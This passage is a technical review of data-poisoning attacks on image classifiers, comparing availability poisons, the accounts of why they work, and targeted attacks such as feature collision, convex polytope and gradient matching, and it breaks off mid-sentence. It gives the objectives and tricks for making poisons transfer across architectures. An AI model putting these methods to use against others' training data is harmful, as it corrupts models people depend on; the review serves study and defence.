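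Six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise scored between 9% and 15%, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, scored 19.7%. The transformer scored about 41% when trained with either error-minimizing or adversarial noise of the same total length, both generated using a ResNet-18. The noise made without a surrogate therefore transferred better than the two kinds made with one. The same ten sets of weights also worked on other ten-class data. A ResNet-18 scored 6.8% on house numbers and 11.7% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

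None of the three explanations therefore accounts for availability poisoning in general. An attacker without a surrogate has no surrogate gradient to align with the victim's and no surrogate capacity to choose. The synthetic patterns aren't non-robust features either, because non-robust features by definition predict the label on ordinary data, and nothing links these patterns to the classes until the attacker adds them. The part of the feature account that still holds is that different networks tend to learn the same kinds of pattern.

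### Sorting perturbations by what they do

The most direct way to test whether these perturbations fool a trained model would be to add each kind to test images and count how many a network trained on clean data misclassifies. Nobody seems to have published such a count for error-minimizing or autoregressive noise. Error-minimizing noise makes a surrogate model more likely to classify images correctly, but that surrogate learned from noisy images, and a network trained on clean ones may respond differently. The synthetic patterns aren't optimized against any network, and trained networks generally tolerate small noise of that kind. These perturbations therefore probably rarely fool a trained model, but this has not been established.

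Random noise provides firmer evidence. An attacker can draw new noise for every image, or draw it once for each class and reuse it. A trained network classifies one image at a time, so on average the two kinds must fool it equally often. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 still reaches about 90% accuracy when trained with per-image noise, and only about 10% when trained with per-class noise. The gap comes from the link between noise and label across the training set, not from the noise's effect on any single image.

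The two-by-two table sorts the perturbations accordingly, with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each kind in brackets.

| | Spoils training | Leaves most of training intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Fools a trained network** | Adversarial examples from a long attack on an ordinary surrogate (6%) | Adversarial examples that Nakkiran built not to transfer (about 76%, calculated) |
| **Probably doesn't** | Error-minimizing noise (20%), synthetic patches (14%), autoregressive noise (12%), one random pattern per class (18%) | New random noise for every image (91%) |

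Fooling a trained model is therefore not sufficient for spoiling training, and almost certainly not necessary. Nakkiran's examples may not be the only entries in the top-right cell. Huang and colleagues trained networks on ordinary adversarial perturbations made in 20 steps, and the networks learned much as usual. Fowl and colleagues later found that perturbations made in 250 steps did spoil training. The number of steps may partly explain the difference, since Fowl and colleagues' poisons weakened with fewer steps.

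Linking a pattern to the label isn't enough to make it transfer, though. The random class patterns that left the ResNet-18 at 18% accuracy left a VGG-19 at 82% and an EfficientNet at 87%. A given architecture learns some patterns more readily than others, and random pixels are evidently a poor choice for transfer.

### Is the pattern just a shortcut?

Yu and colleagues proposed that all these poisons work as shortcuts. The noise predicts the label so easily that the victim model learns it early in training and then learns little about what the objects look like. To measure how easily the noise predicts the label, they trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimizing noise and class-targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial ones, compared with 49.9% on clean images. If this account is right, the poisons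 of Fowl and colleagues may work for a reason that has little to do with natural images.

The simple form of the account, which requires a linear pattern, is wrong. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on autoregressive noise, and the linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of it, compared with 53.9% of clean images. So a pattern can be harder than the photographs for a linear model to fit and still spoil the training of a deep one. A natural repair is to require that the pattern be easy for the victim model to learn, whatever that model is.

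Results in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fit the repaired version better. The table gives the victim models' accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacks that need a surrogate again use a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Clean training data | Error-minimizing | Adversarial | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 17.4% |
| Vision transformer | 90.9% | 27.4% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
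| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 80.7% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 73.3% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 62.1% | 28.5% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Fully connected, two layers | 56.2% | 32.5% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

Autoregressive noise had essentially no effect on fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters to detect it. The adversarial poisons barely affected them either. Differences in architecture can therefore hinder poisoning transfer, but only when they are much larger than those between two modern image networks.

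One result is hard to explain by a linear shortcut alone. Training on error-minimizing noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by seven points, from 39.1% to 32.1%, but lowered a ResNet-18's by seventy. If a linear shortcut were the full explanation, the noise should have harmed the linear classifier at least as badly.

Victims also learn more about the photographs than their test accuracy suggests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze everything in a poisoned ResNet-18 except the last layer, retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images, and kept the best result from any stage of the poisoned training. An untrained network treated the same way reached 36.0%, so anything above that reflects useful features learned from poisoned data. Adversarial poisons gave 70.0%, autoregressive noise 58.7%, and error-minimizing noise 39.6%. (This doesn't make the poisoned images very valuable, since Fowl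 and colleagues' networks did better with 5,000 clean images alone.)

The high figure for adversarial poisons makes sense if their perturbations contain real features attached to the wrong labels, since a new last layer can attach those features to the right labels. The figure also suggests that adversarial and error-minimizing poisons harm training in different ways, although the linear test hardly distinguishes them.

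When a victim trained on autoregressive noise or random class patterns, its test accuracy rose during the first epochs (passes through the data) and then fell to chance. The victim had started to learn the objects before it came to rely on the noise, so a model does not always learn the easy pattern first. Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early, at around the fifteenth epoch, largely defeats random class patterns. Error-minimizing noise stayed effective throughout training. The length of the victim's training can therefore determine whether a poison works, which has no equivalent in an evasion attack on a finished model.

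### The mutual-information account

In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. They took a victim trained on poisoned data and estimated the mutual information between its internal features for clean images, $Z$, and for the poisoned versions of the same images, $Z'$. They claim that effective poisons always reduce it. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 after clean training, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimizing noise, 0.587 with adversarial poisons and 0.562 with autoregressive noise.

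They also proved, under assumptions that include Gaussian features, that

$$R_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;R_{\text{poisoned}}-4\,I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z').$$

Here $R$ is the victim's expected error on clean or poisoned data, $I$ is the mutual information, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, which poisoning doesn't change, and $d$ measures how far apart the two feature distributions are. When $I$ falls, the upper bound on the clean error rises, but the error itself may not, so the theorem is weaker support than it may appear.

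The correlations are more persuasive. Across ten kinds of noise, lost accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with lost mutual information, but only 0.03 with the linear separability of the noise. Including random noise, which does almost no harm, raises the first figure. For the nine actual poisons, the correlation with lost mutual information is 0.70, and it falls to 0.57 without the one that Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information. That is still much higher than the correlation with linear separability, but it is based on only eight poisons.

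Their own poison does show that the idea is useful. It pulls the surrogate's features for poisoned images of the same class close together, and a ResNet-18 trained on it reached only 9.95% accuracy. However, a linear classifier also fits this noise with 99.9% accuracy, so shortcuts could explain the result just as well.

The results of adversarial training are harder for this account to explain. Adversarial training cut the harm from error-minimizing noise from 70 points to half a point, but the drop in mutual information hardly changed (0.072 without it, 0.073 with it). Random noise alone caused a larger drop under adversarial training, and subtracting that leaves 0.035 without adversarial training and 0.021 with it. Even after this subtraction, more than half of the supposed cause remained when nearly all of the harm was gone. Measuring the drop also requires training the victim on the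 poison first, so the measurement is better for describing a spoiled network than for predicting which networks a poison will spoil.

### Victims that start from pretrained weights

All the victims so far started from random parameters. In practice, people often take a network already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested existing poisons on such victims. They trained all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks further on poisoned CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs.

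One of the poisons came from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which clusters the noise tightly within each class so that the noise also works on other data sets. The table compares victim models that have the same architecture but different starting weights.

| Noise | ResNet-18, random start | ResNet-18, pretrained | VGG-11, random start | VGG-11, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.4% | 61.8% | 16.9% | 80.9% |
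| Synthetic patches | 13.5% | 54.2% | 17.2% | 55.6% |
| Transferable unlearnable | 10.7% | 82.7% | 12.8% | 87.7% |

With clean CIFAR-10 data, the pretrained networks reached 84.1% and 88.4%, so the third poison had almost no effect on them. The pretrained and random-start columns may differ in more than the starting point. The random-start figures for error-minimizing noise are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published in 2021. Also, 84.1% is well below what a ResNet-18 normally reaches from scratch, which suggests that the pretrained networks were trained more gently.

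In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on that comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and the poisons grew steadily more effective. The pretraining data also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, victims pretrained on house numbers reached 28.3% accuracy, those pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, reached 48.6%, and those pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.8%.

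To test whether the poisons were weak against pretrained victims only because the surrogate was untrained, Li and colleagues rebuilt them on a pretrained surrogate. With error-minimizing noise, victim accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.5% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. Pretraining the surrogate strengthened the poisons, but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

These poisons depend only coarsely on the training trajectory. They work equally well from different random starts and also work across many architectures, so the victim doesn't need to follow the surrogate's trajectory, whereas some effects in language models require shared initial parameters. The poisons fail when the victim starts with features that make the photographs easy to classify, because it then no longer learns the noise first. An equally good explanation is that a pretrained network has already trained on a lot of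 clean data. Huang and colleagues found that including some clean training data protects victims from error-minimizing noise, much as it does from Fowl and colleagues' poisons.

Li and colleagues then designed a poison for pretrained victims that works somewhat like an evasion attack. They trained the surrogate on correctly labeled images with their own class's noise, while adjusting each class's noise so that adding it to pictures of other classes pushed the surrogate toward predicting the noise's class. The cat noise, for instance, had to make the surrogate classify a picture of a truck as a cat. The pretrained ResNet-18 fell to 14.4% accuracy and the VGG-11 to 22.1%. It seems that noise which merely accompanies the right label is enough for an untrained victim, while a victim that can already recognize a truck requires noise strong enough to override the truck's features. The bottom row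 of the two-by-two table therefore applies only to victims trained from scratch.

### Other tasks

A photograph labeled for one purpose may later be used to train a model for another. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a ResNet-based model to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and segment images, all at once. They used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images with several kinds of annotation, and poisoned the images with error-minimizing noise, autoregressive noise or a method that changes a single pixel in the same way in every image of a class. The poisoned data remained useful for tasks such as segmentation, and the perturbations did little harm overall.

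They suggest that shortcuts for different tasks conflict. A pattern that reveals the class of a whole image doesn't show where one object ends and another begins, so a victim that has to segment the image must still use the rest of its content. The victim trains on the same altered images as before but with a different loss, and the parameter gradient no longer pushes it to rely on the pattern. Because all four tasks share one model, the experiment can't fully separate this effect from the ordinary difficulty of learning several tasks together.

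Li and colleagues found more transfer when they applied noise built for CIFAR-10 classification to segmentation on another data set, Pascal VOC. They measured the overlap between predicted and true outlines. Yu and colleagues' synthetic patches reduced the overlap score for airplanes from 80.9 to 41.3 and for birds from 84.4 to 63.3, but raised it for bicycles from 35.6 to 50.2. Changing the task therefore weakens these poisons but does not reliably make them harmless.

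Ye and colleagues also measured how much the training loss could change if one layer's parameters moved a small fixed distance during training. For most poisons, this number was low in nearly every layer, which means that the victim model was in a flat region of the loss where further training steps achieved little. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons were the exception. Like the last-layer experiment, this result indicates that adversarial poisons affect training differently from the other poisons, although both kinds lead to the same low accuracy.

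### Other training methods

Contrastive learning is a cleaner test than changing the task, because the images and even the final use can stay the same. The network learns representations without labels, and a classifier then learns to predict the labels from them. Zhu and colleagues applied SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, to poisoned images. Accuracy was 91.7% with clean training data and 89.5% with error-minimizing noise, a drop of about two points. The same kind of noise had lowered a supervised ResNet-18's accuracy by seventy points.

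A label-linked pattern should behave this way when the training loss contains no labels. The noise from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, made with a contrastively trained surrogate, reduced accuracy to 56.3%, so matching the training method restored much of the effect. A version of Zhu and colleagues' own poison with stronger augmentation reduced it to 52.8%. These results cover a single contrastive method, but they fit the earlier finding by Li, Wang and colleagues that non-robust features transfer poorly between training methods.

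Adversarial training keeps the labels but changes the images at every step. When Zhu and colleagues let it perturb pixels by up to 8/255, the same limit as for the poisons, victims reached 84.6% accuracy with error-minimizing noise, 84.5% with autoregressive noise and 82.7% with adversarial poisons, compared with 85.1% on clean data. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) suggests why error-minimizing noise fails here. The noise lowers the loss at the image itself, but an adversarial example built from the noisy image can still raise it sharply, so the victim still has plenty to learn. The paper proposes noise that minimizes the loss of adversarial training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this noise held victims to 39.5% accuracy when the training perturbations were at most 4/255, but had no effect at 8/255.

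Adversarial training protects models from autoregressive noise, which contains no natural features, just as well as it protects them from Fowl and colleagues' poisons. Its success against those poisons had seemed to support the feature account, but it would probably work against any faint pattern that training can overwrite, so its success is poor evidence about what a poison contains.

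## Poisons aimed at a single test image

The availability poisons mostly worked by changing all or nearly all of the training images. A targeted poison only has to change how the victim model classifies one image, the target. To do this, the attacker typically alters about 1% of the training images without changing their labels. Each attack either makes the model assign the attacker's chosen label to the target or fails, so researchers repeat the attack on many targets and report a success rate.

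How closely such an attack resembles evasion depends on how much of the victim is still learning when the poison arrives.

### Victims that train only their last layer

Some people take a pretrained network, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on their own images. The rest of the network stays frozen and serves as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features). The new layer is a linear classifier that takes those features as input.

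*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* studies attacks on victims of this kind. The paper points out that an evasion victim's decision boundary may be unknown to the attacker but is fixed, while the boundary of a victim that trains on the poisoned data is "more unpredictable". Freezing the feature extractor removes most of this difficulty, because the features of the poison and the target are then fixed and training can only move linear decision boundaries in that feature space.

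The simplest attack on such a victim is feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced. The attacker takes a picture $x_b$ from the class whose label the target should get, and looks for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$\|x-x_b\|^2+\mu\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the surrogate's feature extractor, $t$ is the target and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the poison looking like $x_b$, and the second moves its features toward the target's. Like StingRay, the attack never simulates the victim's training.

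A poison that is close to the target in the surrogate's feature space may be far from it in the victim's. The convex polytope attack, which the 2019 paper introduced, therefore asks for less. Several poisons together only have to surround the target, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$\phi(t)=\sum_j c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

The paper proves that every linear classifier that gives the poisons their label also gives it to the target exactly when this condition holds. One direction follows from linearity. If the last layer classifies every poison as a ship, each poison has a higher score for "ship" than for "frog". The difference between two linear scores is also linear, so its value at a weighted average of the poisons is the same weighted average of its values at the poisons, which are all positive. The same holds for every other class,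 so the layer classifies the target as a ship too.

As long as the last layer fits the poisons, this argument holds regardless of the optimizer, the last layer's starting values and the other training images. Poisons that surround the target in the surrogate's feature space may still not surround it in the victim's, but that uncertainty is about how two fixed networks differ, as in evasion.

In the paper's main experiment, victims trained a last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned images of ships. The targets were 50 pictures of frogs, and the attacker used 18 surrogates from six architectures. The convex polytope attack succeeded at least about half the time against most of the eight victim architectures, while feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50%.

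When only the victim's last layer was trained and the surrogates had seen none of its training images, the poisons worked better on larger networks. When victims continued training all their layers, the same kind of poison almost never worked, and the few successes were mainly on smaller networks. The surrogates included the ResNet-50 architecture but not ResNet-18, yet a ResNet-18 was the most vulnerable victim and the attack never succeeded on a ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that a large network overfits its training set more, which helps the attacker when the features are fixed, but that it can also learn to distinguish the poisons from the target when its features can change.

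Making the poisons surround the target in several layers at once recovered much of the lost success. The attack then succeeded more than 60% of the time on every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates, but it remained difficult on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates' designs. These victims had started from pretrained weights and changed them in small steps, so they were still much easier to predict than networks trained from scratch.

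### Known and unknown feature extractors

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that isolates the effect of knowing the victim's feature extractor. They pretrained the networks on CIFAR-100, then trained each victim's last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons whose pixels were changed by at most 8/255. The attacker had one ResNet-18. A known victim used that frozen network, and an unknown victim used a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. A similar test used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table also includes bullseye polytope, a later attack that tries to put the target at the center of the poisons.

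| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

(An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 rates for the first two attacks, but the drop from known to unknown victims is just as steep.)

Bullseye polytope usually works on a known extractor, even though the victim trains a new last layer every time. The drop in success on unknown extractors therefore comes mainly from differences between extractors, not from retraining the last layer. It is about as large as the drop that Suciu and colleagues measured for evasion. These poisons depend on distances within the surrogate's encoding, so they probably fail for the same reason as the attacks on internal layers in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

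Using more surrogates improves transfer to unknown networks. With 250 poisons, a tenth of the victim's data, feature collision built on one network succeeded 93% of the time on the known extractor and 17% on unknown ones. When built on several architectures, it succeeded 79% of the time on the known extractor and 69% on unknown ones. The benchmark lists pretrained CIFAR-100 networks of only three architectures, so the surrogates presumably included the architectures of the "unknown" victims. If so, part of the improvement came from having the right architecture.

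### Matching the gradient of a mislabeled image

When the victim trains a model from scratch, the attacker has no fixed feature space to target, because the model learns its features from data that includes the poisons. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks on a ResNet-18 in this setting, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and perturbations limited to 16/255. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of cases, bullseye polytope in 3.75%, and the paper's own attack, gradient matching, in 90%.

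If the attacker could do anything, they would simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label $a$. The victim would then follow the parameter gradient

$$g(w)=\nabla_w\,\ell(a,t,w)$$

and learn the wrong answer. The attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that they have a similar effect on training. Let $G(w)$ be the sum of the parameter gradients of the poisons with their correct labels,

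$$G(w)=\sum_i\nabla_w\,\ell(y_i,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,w).$$

Gradient matching takes a surrogate already trained on clean data, holds its parameters fixed at $\hat w$, and chooses the perturbations $\delta_i$ to make the cosine between $g(\hat w)$ and $G(\hat w)$ as large as possible. If the victim takes a small step $-\eta\,G$, the target's loss under the wrong label changes by about

$$-\eta\,g^\top G=-\eta\,\|g\|\,\|G\|\cos\psi,$$

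where $\psi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever the cosine is positive, fitting the poisons also teaches the model the wrong answer for the target.

The formula looks like the one for evasion, and Geiping and colleagues note the connection to the work of Demontis and colleagues. But the cosine in the evasion formula compares two models at the same input, while the cosine here compares the effects of two sets of images on the same model. A high value means that the poison is a good substitute for the mislabeled target in the surrogate, but not necessarily in the victim. The attack avoids computing the poisoning gradient.

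### Why the match may not last

Both gradients depend on the parameters, which change throughout training. A linear model with two weights shows the problem. Let the loss be half the squared error, so the parameter gradient for an input $x$ with label 1 is $(w^\top x-1)\,x$. The poison is $(2,1)$, the target is $(1,2)$, and the attacker wants the model to output 1 for the target.

At $w=(0,0)$ both outputs are 0, which is too low. The gradients are $-(2,1)$ and $-(1,2)$, and their cosine is 0.8, so a step that improves the fit to the poison also moves the target's output toward 1. At $w=(0.8,\,0)$ the poison's output is 1.6 and the target's is 0.8. Fitting the poison now requires lowering its output, which also lowers the target's output, away from 1. The cosine is −0.8, and the same poison now works against the attacker even though only the weights have changed.

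Suppose that, from some point in training onward, the cosine between $g$ and the gradient of the whole training loss stays above a fixed positive value, and the steps are small enough. Geiping and colleagues proved that gradient matching then lowers the target's loss under the wrong label at every step, and that the gradient of this loss tends to zero. They call the cosine condition their strongest assumption, since the attack only optimizes the cosine at $\hat w$, while the victim starts somewhere else and passes through many other states. The result also doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the gradient can tend to zero while the loss is still too high to change the victim's answer.

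Geiping and colleagues checked the assumption by training a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 and measuring the cosine in each epoch. It started positive in both networks. It stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, so ordinary training worked against the wrong label. A match made at one state of one network can therefore last through another network's training, at least when the two have the same architecture. It is less clear why the match lasts. They observe that with unlimited perturbations the poison could be a copy of the target, which would match at every state, but poisons within 16/255 are far from copies.

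Poisons built without data augmentation can fail against a victim that trains with it. They succeeded every time when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when it randomly cropped and flipped its training images. Applying random crops and flips while building the poisons raised that second rate to 91.25%. Each test used only ten targets, so these rates are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

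### Other architectures

Geiping and colleagues tested transfer to other architectures on the from-scratch part of the Schwarzschild benchmark, which allows 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with the same share of poison but twice the pixel limit. The table gives success rates for gradient matching, always with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

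| Victim | Geiping and colleagues, 8/255 | Schwarzschild and colleagues, 8/255 | He and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, new random start | 45% | 45% | 73.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 36% | 25% | 68.5% |
| VGG11 | 8% | 8% | 42.9% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | – | – | 36.2% |

The ranking of the architectures is the same in all three columns. Each number comes from 100 trials, so chance could explain the disagreement over MobileNetV2, but not the gap between ResNet-18 and VGG11. That gap is proportionally smaller with larger perturbations, as is often the case in evasion attacks, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

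Geiping and colleagues then built poisons on several surrogates at once. Using four ResNet-18s raised success on ResNet-18 victims to 55% but left it at 7% on VGG11 victims. Using two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s and two VGG11s raised success on VGG11 to 35%. Averaging over ResNet-18s with different random starts therefore didn't help the poison work on VGG11, while adding VGG11 surrogates did. This fits the idea that the two architectures respond differently to the same training images. It doesn't show that gradient alignment between surrogate and victim predicts which victims a poison will work on, because none of these experiments relates success to the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients.

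He and colleagues tried to make the poison less dependent on the surrogate's exact parameters. If $Q(w)$ is the target's loss under the attacker's label, their method looks for poisons that keep it low even at the worst parameters near the surrogate's:

$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q(w^\star+v).$$

This resembles the argument for smooth surrogates, where the aim is also to avoid exploiting a peak that exists in only one model. Here, though, the parameters vary instead of the input, and the surrogate is no smoother than before. Success rose from 73.1% to 80.1% on ResNet-18, from 42.9% to 47.6% on VGG11, and by similar amounts on the other two architectures. With 50 repetitions per setting, chance could explain any one of these gains, but it is encouraging that all four are in the same direction. The method seems to make the poison somewhat stronger on every architecture without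 closing the gap between them.

Gradient matching can also have some effect when the attacker knows almost nothing about the victim model. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to poison 0.1% of ImageNet, with a larger perturbation limit of 32/255, and uploaded the data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. In five training runs for one target, the attacker's label was always among the model's top five predictions but ranked first only once.

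A newer attack, *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), estimates the effect of training more directly. It uses influence functions, which approximate how the trained parameters would shift if a training example changed. Rosser and colleagues report that editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data can compete with inserting explicit poison examples, and they also found transfer across architectures.

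### Changing the victim's training

A targeted poison can fail for reasons other than an unknown architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced two older attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, in roughly their original set-ups and changed one thing at a time. For feature collision, a small AlexNet-style network continues training all its layers on the poisoned data. For convex polytope, a ResNet-18 trains only its last layer. Adam and SGD are two common optimizers.

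| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation and rescaled inputs, Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation and rescaled inputs, SGD | 51% | 12% |
| Pixel limit of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Known ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% |
| Unknown architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

(The paper's main text gives 19% in place of the 12%.)

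The augmentation and rescaling caused feature collision's success rate to fall from 92% to 51%, and switching the optimizer to SGD didn't lower it any further. Both changes reduced the convex polytope attack's success. The changes affected only the victim's earlier training on clean data, and the attacker still had a copy of the resulting network. The drops therefore show that some ways of training a network make it harder to poison, not that the poisons failed to transfer.

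Feature collision succeeded only 4% of the time on an unknown ResNet-18, but it did no better on a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, so the attacker's lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low rate. The convex polytope attack's drop from 88% to 16% does look like a failure of transfer, but the unknown victim was a MobileNetV2, and the paper doesn't report the attack's success rate on a known MobileNetV2 in this set-up.

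The size of the training set can affect an attack's success rate even when the share of poison stays at 1%. With 5 poisons among 500 images, feature collision succeeded 46% of the time and the convex polytope attack succeeded every time. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, feature collision succeeded 78% of the time and convex polytope 26%. The attack that looks stronger on a small data set may therefore look weaker on a large one. In the benchmark's own set-up, neither attack's success rate showed a steady trend with size.

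Gradient matching is less fragile in these respects. In He and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 73.1% of the time when the victim used SGD and 80.2% when it used Adam. The largest drop, to 58.4%, came when the victim blended pairs of training images. Gradient matching may also weaken with longer training. Geiping and colleagues reported a 90% success rate with the same share of poison and the same pixel limit, compared with about 73% for He and colleagues, who attribute the difference to training victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. We would expect this effect if the gradients match less closely as training continues.

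The attack can work even if the victim trains on only part of the data the attacker prepared. Geiping and colleagues randomly removed 70% of a poisoned ImageNet training set, including poisoned images, and the attack still worked in three of five runs. With half the data removed, it worked in all five, or in four if the surrogate had also trained on only half of the data. Five runs are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show that the poison doesn't require one particular set of clean images.

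### Some images are easier to poison than others

Even with the architecture, data and training settings fixed, success varies from image to image and from run to run. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, with each of the nine other classes as the attacker's label. They repeated each of the 900 attacks with eight random initializations of a ResNet-18. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked all eight times, 17.44% worked three times or fewer, and the remaining 23.89% worked four to seven times.

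Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which images are easy to poison without running an attack. They trained $M$ networks on clean data from different random starts, for $N$ epochs each, and after every epoch checked whether the network classified the image $t$ correctly. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of these checks that the image passes:

$$\text{EPA}(t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(t)=y_t\}.$$

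Here $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after epoch $n$, $y_t$ is the correct label, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the network's prediction matches that label and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, an image that the networks get right in 3,000 of 4,000 checks scores 0.75. It should be hard to make networks misclassify an image that they learn early and keep getting right, while an image whose predicted label keeps changing should already lie near a decision boundary.

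For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Success was also lower for high-scoring images in the other nine classes. Some low-scoring images are so hard that clean networks usually misclassify them (one car scored 0.0275), and an attack succeeds trivially if its target label is the one the network already predicts. Xu and colleagues counted 1,135 such cases among 9,000 image-label pairs across all classes, too few to explain the gap.

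A finished network's high confidence in an image's correct class doesn't mean the image is hard to poison. In a further test, with airplanes as targets and "bird" as the attacker's label, Xu and colleagues took low-scoring images that the final network still classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time on these and 46.8% of the time on high-scoring images, even though average confidence was slightly higher on the easily poisoned ones (0.9999 against 0.9985). The test only included high-confidence images, so low confidence could still be a warning sign.

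The pattern also appeared in a version of the test that trained only the last layer and computed the score from the network's confidence. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-scoring images and 94.7% of low-scoring ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. The clean networks classified all of these images correctly at the end of training.

The attacker's choice of label also matters. For ships, average success was 67% with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. To predict this difference, Xu and colleagues took a clean network and computed the smallest single step along $-g$ that makes it give the target the attacker's label. Gradient matching is designed to imitate this direction. In eight of the ten classes, the average step was shorter for the easiest label than for the hardest, though the difference was small compared with the spread between images.

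All these attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training method. In the from-scratch tests, the surrogate and victim differed only in the random aspects of training, so the results are evidence about transfer between runs of the same kind. An image's score comes from clean networks that the attacker didn't use, so separate runs must share part of what makes the image vulnerable. In the formula for linear classifiers, this vulnerability corresponds to the victim's own sensitivity, $\|p\|$, and not to the angle between two models' gradients. The experiments don't show whether an airplane image that is easy to poison in a ResNet-18 is also easy to poison in a VGG11 when the attacker only has the ResNet-18.

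Small transfer experiments can mislead because their results may depend on which targets were chosen. Many of Geiping and colleagues' comparisons used ten targets, and almost any surrogate would look good on ten easy images. Using the same targets for every victim, as the benchmark does, avoids part of this problem.

Comparing the images with the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores also makes EPA look more useful than it is for an ordinary image. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching. The weaker correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in success, so for most images EPA hardly helps predict whether gradient matching will work.

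The measure failed on TinyImageNet. Gradient matching succeeded least often on the low-scoring images, where it should have been easiest. With one label, it succeeded 25% of the time on low-scoring images and 65.6% on high-scoring ones; with another, the rates were 53.1% and 78.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' predictions fluctuate throughout training. The failure could also be partly noise, because the scores came from 8 networks instead of 100, and the reported rates are all multiples of 1/32, which would fit groups of four images with eight runs each.

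## Whether different models respond alike to the same change in data

Poisons built by gradient matching on a ResNet-18 worked much less often on VGG11s than on new ResNet-18s, perhaps because the two architectures respond differently to the same altered images. If so, the relevant comparison between surrogate and victim is their data influence, which is how a model's output changes after retraining on altered data. Data influence covers the whole of training, so using it doesn't require assuming that training converges or that the alteration is small. Several groups have measured or estimated it, mostly for purposes unrelated to attacks.

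### Measuring agreement

Take $m$ versions of a training set, $D_1,\dots,D_m$. Train model A on each version and record some output $f_A(D_i)$, such as its loss on a test set or its confidence in one label. Do the same for model B. The agreement between them is the ordinary correlation across the versions,

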